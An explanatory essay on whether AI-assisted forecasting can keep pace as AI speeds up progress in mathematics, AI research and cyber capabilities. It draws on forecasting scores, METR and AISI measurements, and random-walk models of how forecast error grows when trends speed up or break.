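# Can AI-Assisted Forecasting Keep Pace When AI Accelerates the Events Being Forecast?

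## What would it mean for forecasting to keep pace?

Forecasting means estimating how likely a future event is, or how large some quantity will be. Governments, companies and investors use forecasts to decide what to prepare for. Past data on politics, conflict and technology are often thin, so much of the forecasting in these areas has relied on the judgment of people who read widely. AI systems now make such forecasts too, and on some tests they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. AI has also begun to speed up some of the events that people most want forecast, including progress in mathematics and in AI itself. Whether the gain in forecasting makes up for the faster events depends partly on what "keeping pace" means.

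### From a question to an outcome

A question about mathematics shows how a forecast works. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10%, 20% and 60%.

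Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his own answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Mayland started with the question's wording, which defined "solved" as accepted by the Clay Institute. The institute accepts a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to be accepted by the end of 2027. Mayland put the chance at 2%.

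For the later dates, Mayland looked for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. One candidate was the single solution in the 25 years since the prize began. He preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average, which makes solutions look even rarer. He weighed this against a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Finally, Mayland ran a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it, and settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

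On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the AI showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up", or break down. Yet LEAP's question has not resolved, meaning that its outcome is not yet known and the forecasts cannot be scored. The outcome depends on the Clay Institute's decision, which cannot come before September 2028 under the two-year rule. The 2027 version of the question is therefore on course to resolve "no", which would give Mayland's 2% forecast an almost perfect score even though AI solved one of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

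A plainer rule avoids some of this trouble. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, ran the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* with a deadline of July 2025. The 75 people who answered gave a combined probability of 0.8%. The deadline passed with no solution, and the forecast was ready to score.

### What the score measures

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

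(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scorers average the results over many questions, and a lower score is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which is the score of an uninformed forecast, as Karger, Chen and colleagues note in *ForecastBench* (2024). Their paper describes an ongoing test that compares human and AI forecasters.

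The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states f. The expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which rearranges to

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when f equals q, so exaggerating or hedging can only worsen the expected score. The second term remains no matter how good the forecaster is, because it reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and nearly zero for tomorrow's sunrise.

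A raw score therefore means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Even the best possible forecast of a coin toss scores far worse than an effortless forecast that the sun will rise. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses the sunrise example to make the same point about the share of questions a forecaster gets right. In ForecastBench's first round, the same group of superforecasters scored 0.118 on questions built from data series, such as whether protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%, and 0.074 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench measures how far a forecast is from the crowd's latest probability, which is usually an easier test than comparing it with the outcome. Fair comparisons use the same questions for everyone, or at least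 compare each score with a simple baseline, such as always giving the base rate.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good Brier score also requires distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

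Calibration can only be judged over many questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. If OpenAI's announcement resolves that question as yes, their Brier score is 0.95² = 0.9025, where 1 is the worst possible. But events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration, and Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

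### Who forecasts, and how far ahead

A forecast's horizon is the calendar time between when it is made and when it resolves. ForecastBench poses each data-series question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. A forecaster's useful range is the longest horizon at which it beats a stated simple baseline. Beyond that horizon, a decision-maker would do as well using the baseline.

The idea of a superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that recruited thousands of volunteers online. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, reports that the team won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011, with more than 200 questions about world events. It also reports that the top 2% of the team's forecasters, who were grouped into elite teams each year, did not fall back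 towards the average the following year. The questions looked months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so this record is weak evidence of how well people can forecast five or ten years ahead.

Prediction markets draw probabilities from people who bet. In an example from Fortune, the exchange Kalshi put the odds of an event at 15%, so a $15 bet would have paid $100 if it happened. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, so traders and onlookers read the price as a probability. The exact terms of a contract matter here too. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a contract that pays only if the Clay Institute announces an award, and only for "a positive proof as originally stated", with counterexamples generally excluded. Its holders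 now have to work out whether a proof that fluid equations can blow up counts as a positive proof or a counterexample. In one snapshot, the price rose with the time allowed, from 3% for an award before 2027 to 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

An AI forecaster is a system built on one or more language models that researches a question and gives a probability or a range of values. Astral Codex Ten describes a trial of one, from the company FutureSearch, on whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. After five minutes the system returned 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These answers are similar, but nobody can score them until 2040. Many people will use such systems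 as one input among several, and "AI-assisted forecasting" covers everything from a person consulting a chatbot to a fully automatic system.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

One way for AI forecasting to keep pace is to match the best human forecasters. Researchers test this by giving both the same questions, so that difficulty affects both alike. AI has probably reached parity on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant gap between the best bots and Metaculus's pro forecasters, the top human forecasters whom the site pays. However, if the world becomes harder to predict, AI could still match people while both become less accurate.

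Keeping pace can also mean maintaining accuracy at a fixed horizon, so that forecasts made a year ahead are as good after events speed up as they were before. When change is faster, more happens in each year, so forecasters have more chances to be wrong. A fair test asks the same kinds of question every year, because scores could otherwise fall only because the question writers had moved to harder kinds of question.

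The Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, is an example of forecasting failing at a fixed horizon. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast put a proof in the 2040s. By November it had moved to about 2035, and then the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users seldom update their forecasts, so informed people probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the published date, though nowhere near as early as 2026. People remember this case because it was a surprise, and a single surprise doesn't show that forecasts are becoming less accurate.

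For someone making a decision, forecasting keeps pace if it gives them enough lead time to act. An editor planning the front page needs hours of warning, while a university redesigning its doctoral programme needs years. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), so an observer who waited for the run to start would have had less than four days' warning. Hassabis's remark gave about twenty months' warning, but its value was hard to judge at the time. The LEAP experts who gave high probabilities often cited it as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

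A forecast can also become accurate too late. Traders were betting on whether P versus NP, a central open problem in computer science, would be resolved before 2028. After the Riemann proof, they raised the price of "yes" from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction. Even if the new price is right, an institution that needs two years to prepare would have had to start while the price was still low.

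A hypothetical example shows how parity can hold while the other two fail. A banking regulator wants to know which kinds of attack AI systems will soon be able to carry out on bank software. It needs nine months to write a rule and get the banks to comply, and it acts only on forecasts that score 0.12 or better. Each January it asks a team of superforecasters and an AI forecaster the same kinds of question. By the fourth year, AI progress is three times as fast as in the first.

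| Brier score (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 12 months ahead | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| AI forecaster, 12 months ahead | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Base rate alone, 12 months ahead | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Superforecasters, 4 months ahead | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| AI forecaster, 4 months ahead | 0.08 | 0.12 |

By the fourth year, the AI forecaster has caught up with the human forecasters. As much now changes in four months as changed in twelve at the start, and over that amount of change the AI's score has improved from 0.16 to 0.12. But its twelve-month forecasts are now worse than in the first year and barely beat the base rate. The regulator needs nine months' warning. It once got twelve from its superforecasters, but now neither they nor the AI can give it more than about four at the standard it requires, so the rule arrives five months late. A bank's security team that can install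 a fix in two weeks still has enough warning.

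## Which events is AI speeding up, and by how much?

The banking regulator's example assumed that AI progress had become three times as fast. In the best measurement so far, which covers a single company, it had become about twice as fast. AI's effect on the pace of other events varies widely. AI does part of the work in some of them, such as AI research, mathematics and attacks on computer networks. Others are people's reactions to AI, such as buying, regulating or misusing it. Elections and many other events would happen at nearly the same pace without AI.

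### AI research at Anthropic

METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

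The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On Anthropic's internal version, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only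 the released models could argue for a single jump, with the model Mythos, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would leave progress at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. This is the weakest part of the assessment for an outside reader because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

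Anthropic's faster improvement may instead be a one-time gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change a year later. If the cause was the same, METR has overestimated AI's contribution, though the pace of improvement has still doubled.

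Much larger numbers also circulate, and they measure something else. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the doubled pace back to the labour behind it. Cotra also works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two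 equally,

speed of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour needed to double the pace of progress to about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. By this estimate, a forecaster who assumes that AI progress speeds up as much as code output or labour will expect far too much progress.

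### Pretraining at OpenAI

A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they measure the prediction error as loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

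Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

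The ratio is large partly because the earlier decline was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers and does not affect pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

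The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and OpenAI's president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep fall reflects a backlog of research and should level off once that backlog clears. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fall should continue through 2027. The small size of OpenAI's test sample could also explain part of the break, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

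Whatever the cause, the models' abilities have not improved seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports Anthropic's loss, which also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

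### Attacks on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, against a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat the hardest one in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

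The two announcements came about eight months apart. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest test to last "for a lot longer". Two dates aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress, because there is no scale for how much harder the later network was. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Still, the gap is shorter than the nine months that the regulator in the earlier example needed to write a rule.

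### Reactions to AI

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration could occur without either of the two main companies growing faster than before. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share of revenue does. It is a little under fivefold when Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue and nearly sevenfold when it has half. If both companies keep their pace, total growth can never exceed tenfold, a limit that a forecaster can see in advance by looking at each company separately.

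A rule takes effect only after someone decides that its conditions have been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it, while the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR similarly disagreed with the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Forecasting when Anthropic will announce that it has met a threshold therefore requires forecasting the company's judgment as well as its technology.

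Harm from hacking hasn't risen with the test results so far. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, even as near-daily use of AI more than doubled. Attackers need access and a motive as well as a capable model, and defenders can use the same models. But incidents have been flat for only a matter of months, so a delayed rise is still possible.

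*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Individual buyers can outpace the market. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Newer chips also do more with the same raw power, so the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li).

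### Events AI barely touches

Constitutions and statutes set election dates, so faster AI progress doesn't make elections more frequent. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, and a forecast made a year before the vote still has to account for one campaign, though AI may change what the candidates argue about.

Lawmaking has more room to speed up, since a legislature can hurry in an emergency, but committees, negotiations and votes ordinarily take years. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, and ChatGPT was released midway through. AI can draft an amendment in minutes, but the member states still have to agree on it.

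Economy-wide output and employment are harder to classify. AI is a fast-growing part of a very large total, so its growth can be hard to see. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of the economy and doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total output then grows by about 3%, which would be unremarkable in the United States. If the industry doubles again the next year, growth is close to 4%. Steady national figures are therefore weak evidence that individual industries aren't changing quickly, and they could begin to move within a few years. Employment totals can also hide change when hiring falls in one occupation and rises in another. Output and employment are the least certain members of this group because a speed-up could have begun without showing in the totals.

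A question's wording can change which group it belongs to. AI strongly affects when someone solves a Millennium Prize Problem, but has almost no influence on the Clay Institute's two-year wait before accepting the solution.

### What kind of acceleration?

Some events have moved to a faster but steady rate. METR's "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. It used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, it has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be off by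 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A change like this breaks forecasters' trend line once, and they can draw a new one after enough new data. The change may not reach every ability. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, while the fourth, in which models get no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, continued on a single straight line.

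A rate that keeps rising is a bigger problem than one that is faster but steady, because the two look alike at first. Suppose progress has just gone from one unit a year to two. If it stays at two, it will total 1 unit over the next six months and 6 units over the next three years. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the totals will be about 1.2 units and about 20. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to distinguish the two cases after six months.

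AI research could take the steeper path if better models speed up the work that produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power for experiments would hold research back. Compute could still become the limit later, and the slower growth in chip sales makes that more likely. By Cotra's reasoning, if improvements keep getting harder to find, AI has to give researchers increasing help just to keep progress at its doubled rate. If that help stopped growing, progress would slow again, so we can't assume the steady path either.

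Forecasters have no base rate for a new kind of event. Before GPT-6 Astra, attempts on AISI's hardest network had failed, which was consistent with success being years away or a single release away. Forecasting a new ability from a smoother quantity, such as loss, requires knowing at what level of loss the ability will appear. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

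## Why does faster change reduce how far ahead we can forecast?

Even if a forecaster knows that progress has doubled in speed and allows for it, their year-ahead forecasts will probably be less accurate than before, because more happens in each year. A simple model of a trend gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost.

### A trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how the costs of 53 technologies and products fell over time, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. Their model uses the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

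this year's value = last year's value + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, so a K of 0.15 means the cost typically lands about 15% off the trend each year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks don't fade. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

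The forecaster doesn't know the drift and estimates it by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years. A forecast t years ahead starts from the latest value and adds t times that estimate. Its expected squared error is

K²(t + t²/m).

The first term, K²t, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The shocks are independent, so their variances add, and t years of them have a variance of K²t. The second term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and forecasting t years ahead multiplies the error in that average by t, so its variance becomes K²t²/m. The two terms are equal when t equals m, where the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. At shorter horizons most of the error comes from future shocks, and at longer ones most of it comes from the misjudged drift.

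Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates, using only the five years of data before each date. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts because shocks in neighbouring years tend to push in the same direction. A version of the model that allows for this matched the data well. Error bars also need to be wider because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years. With five years of data, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K².

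### When everything runs twice as fast

With five years of data, the expected squared error is 1.2K² one year ahead and 2.8K² two years ahead. If everything runs twice as fast, each calendar year contains as much drift and as many shocks as two years did before, so a one-year forecast becomes as hard as a two-year forecast used to be. Its expected squared error rises from 1.2K² to 2.8K², and the typical error, which is the square root, rises by a factor of about 1.5.

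The result depends on how much of the past still helps predict the future. In the table, one unit of history is the amount of change that used to take a year.

| Speed | Usable history | Squared error one year ahead | Typical error, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 units | 1.2K² | 1 |
| Doubled | 5 units | 2.8K² | 1.5 |
| Doubled | 2 units | 4.0K² | 1.8 |
| Doubled | 10 units | 2.4K² | 1.4 |
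| Doubled | Unlimited | 2.0K² | 1.3 |

If the speed-up makes most of the old record irrelevant and only two units still apply, the typical error is 1.8 times what it was. Five years at the new speed provide ten units of history, which lowers the error to 1.4 times its original size. Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would make errors 1.3 times as large as before. In this model, better trend-fitting therefore can't make up for a doubling of speed. The forecaster also needs some advance knowledge of the shocks, such as how good an unreleased AI model is.

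Faster change increases forecast error more when shocks are correlated. With the correlation that Farmer and Lafond estimated, doubling the speed of change multiplies the one-year error by about 1.8 instead of 1.5. This factor rises with the horizon, towards a limit of two.

All this assumes that the shocks speed up along with the drift. The drift doesn't appear in the error formula, so a fast trend is as easy to forecast as a slow one if the shocks are the same size. If AI made progress faster but no more erratic, forecasters could adjust the drift and be as accurate as before. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest this is unlikely. In one of their fitted curves, technologies that improved twice as fast had yearly shocks about 1.65 times as large. If the same changes simply happened twice as fast, yearly shocks would be only 1.4 times as large. But this evidence compares different technologies,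 and a single technology that speeds up might behave differently.

### When the trend breaks

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows about the speed-up. Errors are much larger when nobody has noticed a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of growth. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every 8 months and, just after the forecast, starts doubling every 4. After a year, the forecaster expects it to have grown by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, but it has grown by a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8, which is 2.8 times the forecast. After two years, the forecaster expects growth by a factor of 8 but the quantity has grown by a factor of 64, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 8.

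Random shocks partly cancel, so their combined effect on the logarithm typically grows with the square root of time. A trend break adds error in the same direction every month, so its effect grows in direct proportion to time.

The UK's AISI found something similar when it measured AI models' time horizons, in METR's sense, on hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Time horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly 6-fold at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

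AISI couldn't tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. After a one-off jump, forecasts from the old trend stay too low by the same factor, but if the trend itself has become faster, the error grows every month. Fast progress had also left the test with few tasks hard enough to measure further gains. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the new models solved almost all of them. A forecaster then has to switch to a harder test, which has a shorter record of past results.

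In *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, the economist David Hendry compares forecasts that fail in this way to the forecast landing date of a moon rocket that a meteor knocks off course. The date turns out badly wrong, even though the engineers' model and Newton's laws were sound. Hendry calls the equivalent in economics a location shift, a change in the average around which a quantity moves. For a growing quantity, that can be its average growth rate.

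A location shift, meaning a change in the average, does more damage than most flaws in a model. A model that leaves out an important variable makes larger errors, but if averages stay the same, those errors are no larger in the future than they were in the past, and they fall on both sides of the outcome. When the average moves, the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one, so its errors all have the same sign until someone re-estimates it. In the 2008 recession, statistical models that had fitted Britain's past growth well repeatedly forecast a return to normal growth. Adjusting each forecast by the model's latest error avoided the long run of misses but made the forecasts more erratic. In calmer periods, such adjustments make forecasts worse.

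Faster change may also bring breaks closer together. Suppose breaks come at random, on average once every five years at the old speed. If change becomes twice as fast and breaks become twice as frequent, the chance of at least one during a one-year forecast rises from 18% to 33%. Breaks caused by new inventions might follow this pattern, while those caused by elections or annual budgets would still follow the calendar.

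A trend break does less damage to a forecast when the trend is slow. Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks, and their forecast errors still grew roughly as the model predicts, but most of their technologies improved by less than 15% a year. If a technology that improves by 5% a year switches to 10%, a forecast made just before the switch is only about 5% off after a year. If a quantity that grows nearly threefold a year doubles its speed, the forecast is off by a factor of 2.8 after a year.

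### Old data or new data?

After a trend break, the forecaster has to decide how much old data to keep. Including old data biases the estimated drift towards its previous value, but using only new data makes the estimate noisy because there are few observations. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the usual advice to discard all data from before the break can make forecasts worse. Old data are most worth keeping when the break was small and recent, and the older observations were less noisy than the newer ones.

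The random-walk model makes the choice concrete. Suppose the drift changed by δ, with p years of data from before the break and n years since. Averaging all the data gives an estimate with a bias of δp/(n + p) and a variance of K²/(n + p). The new data alone give no bias but a variance of K²/n. Using everything produces the smaller squared error when

δ² < K²(1/n + 1/p).

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year with a K (the typical size of the yearly shocks) of 0.15. If the fall sped up to 15% a year, a forecaster would need about 12 years of new data before discarding the old data improved the forecasts. If a quantity instead switched from doubling every 8 months to every 4, a forecaster with five years of old data would do better without them after about nine months, even if the quantity were as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing, which had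 the largest shocks in the study.

This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Forecasters usually know neither, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging several forecasts, each made from a different length of history.

Recognising that a trend has changed also takes time. When METR first published its time-horizon trend, it noted a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster rate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and confirming it required results from later models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using data that run to November 2025, so anyone still forecasting from the old trend by then had been using an outdated rate for about a year and a half.

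Even after a break in a trend is confirmed, the new path remains uncertain. Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later data on four measures of AI capability. On the three measures where progress had sped up, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fit best, but several curves that bend upwards did about as well. The candidates ranged from a curve that accelerates slightly to one that reaches infinity on a finite date.

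### How fast skill has to improve

The effect of speed on a forecaster's useful range, the longest horizon at which it still beats a simple baseline, follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a forecaster can see R units of change ahead, where one unit again takes a year at the old speed. If events run s times as fast, the useful range in calendar years is

R/s.

The calendar range of a forecast is R/s, so to keep it constant, R has to grow by the same factor as s. If events become three times as fast, the forecaster has to see three times as far in units of change to keep the same calendar range. When both keep growing, R has to double at least as often as s does.

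Suppose a forecaster has a useful range of 12 months. Its skill improves enough to double R every two years, but the speed of events, s, doubles every year. After two years R has doubled and s has quadrupled, so the useful range is 6 months. After four years it is 3 months. If the speed had instead doubled once and then stayed constant, the range would have fallen to 6 months immediately, and the same improvement in skill would have restored it within two years. Steady improvement can therefore make up for any single increase in speed, but not for a speed that keeps growing faster than R.

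If the speed is still rising, dividing by s slightly overstates how far ahead we can forecast, because events keep speeding up after the forecast is made. If the speed doubles every year, change that would take 12 months at today's pace takes about 9.

Doubling R is hard. In the random-walk model with five units of history, a forecaster has to cut its typical error by about 35% to be as accurate two units ahead as it used to be one unit ahead. Matching that accuracy four units ahead requires a cut of almost 60%. This may be easier or harder for real forecasters, depending on how quickly their accuracy falls with the horizon, which has to be measured.

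How far ahead a forecaster appears useful also depends on the baseline. Faster change makes a base rate from old data less accurate, so a forecaster can keep beating it even as the forecasts become too inaccurate to act on. A decision-maker with a fixed standard of accuracy should apply that standard directly, as the banking regulator did in the earlier example.

### Thresholds and new kinds of event

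Many important forecasts are about when something will cross a threshold, and faster growth can make that date less uncertain. Suppose nobody knows whether an AI ability will appear when some index reaches 100 or 200. The date is uncertain by 8 months if the index doubles every 8 months, but by only 4 if it doubles every 4. The time left to prepare shrinks by the same proportion, so faster growth helps someone who wants an accurate date more than someone who needs a fixed amount of warning.

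Ecologists have studied whether systems show warning signs before they cross a threshold. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement looks more like the one before. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, looked for such signs in simulated populations that collapse when harvesting becomes too heavy. They increased the harvest at ten different speeds, kept it constant in a comparison case, and ran each simulation 100 times.

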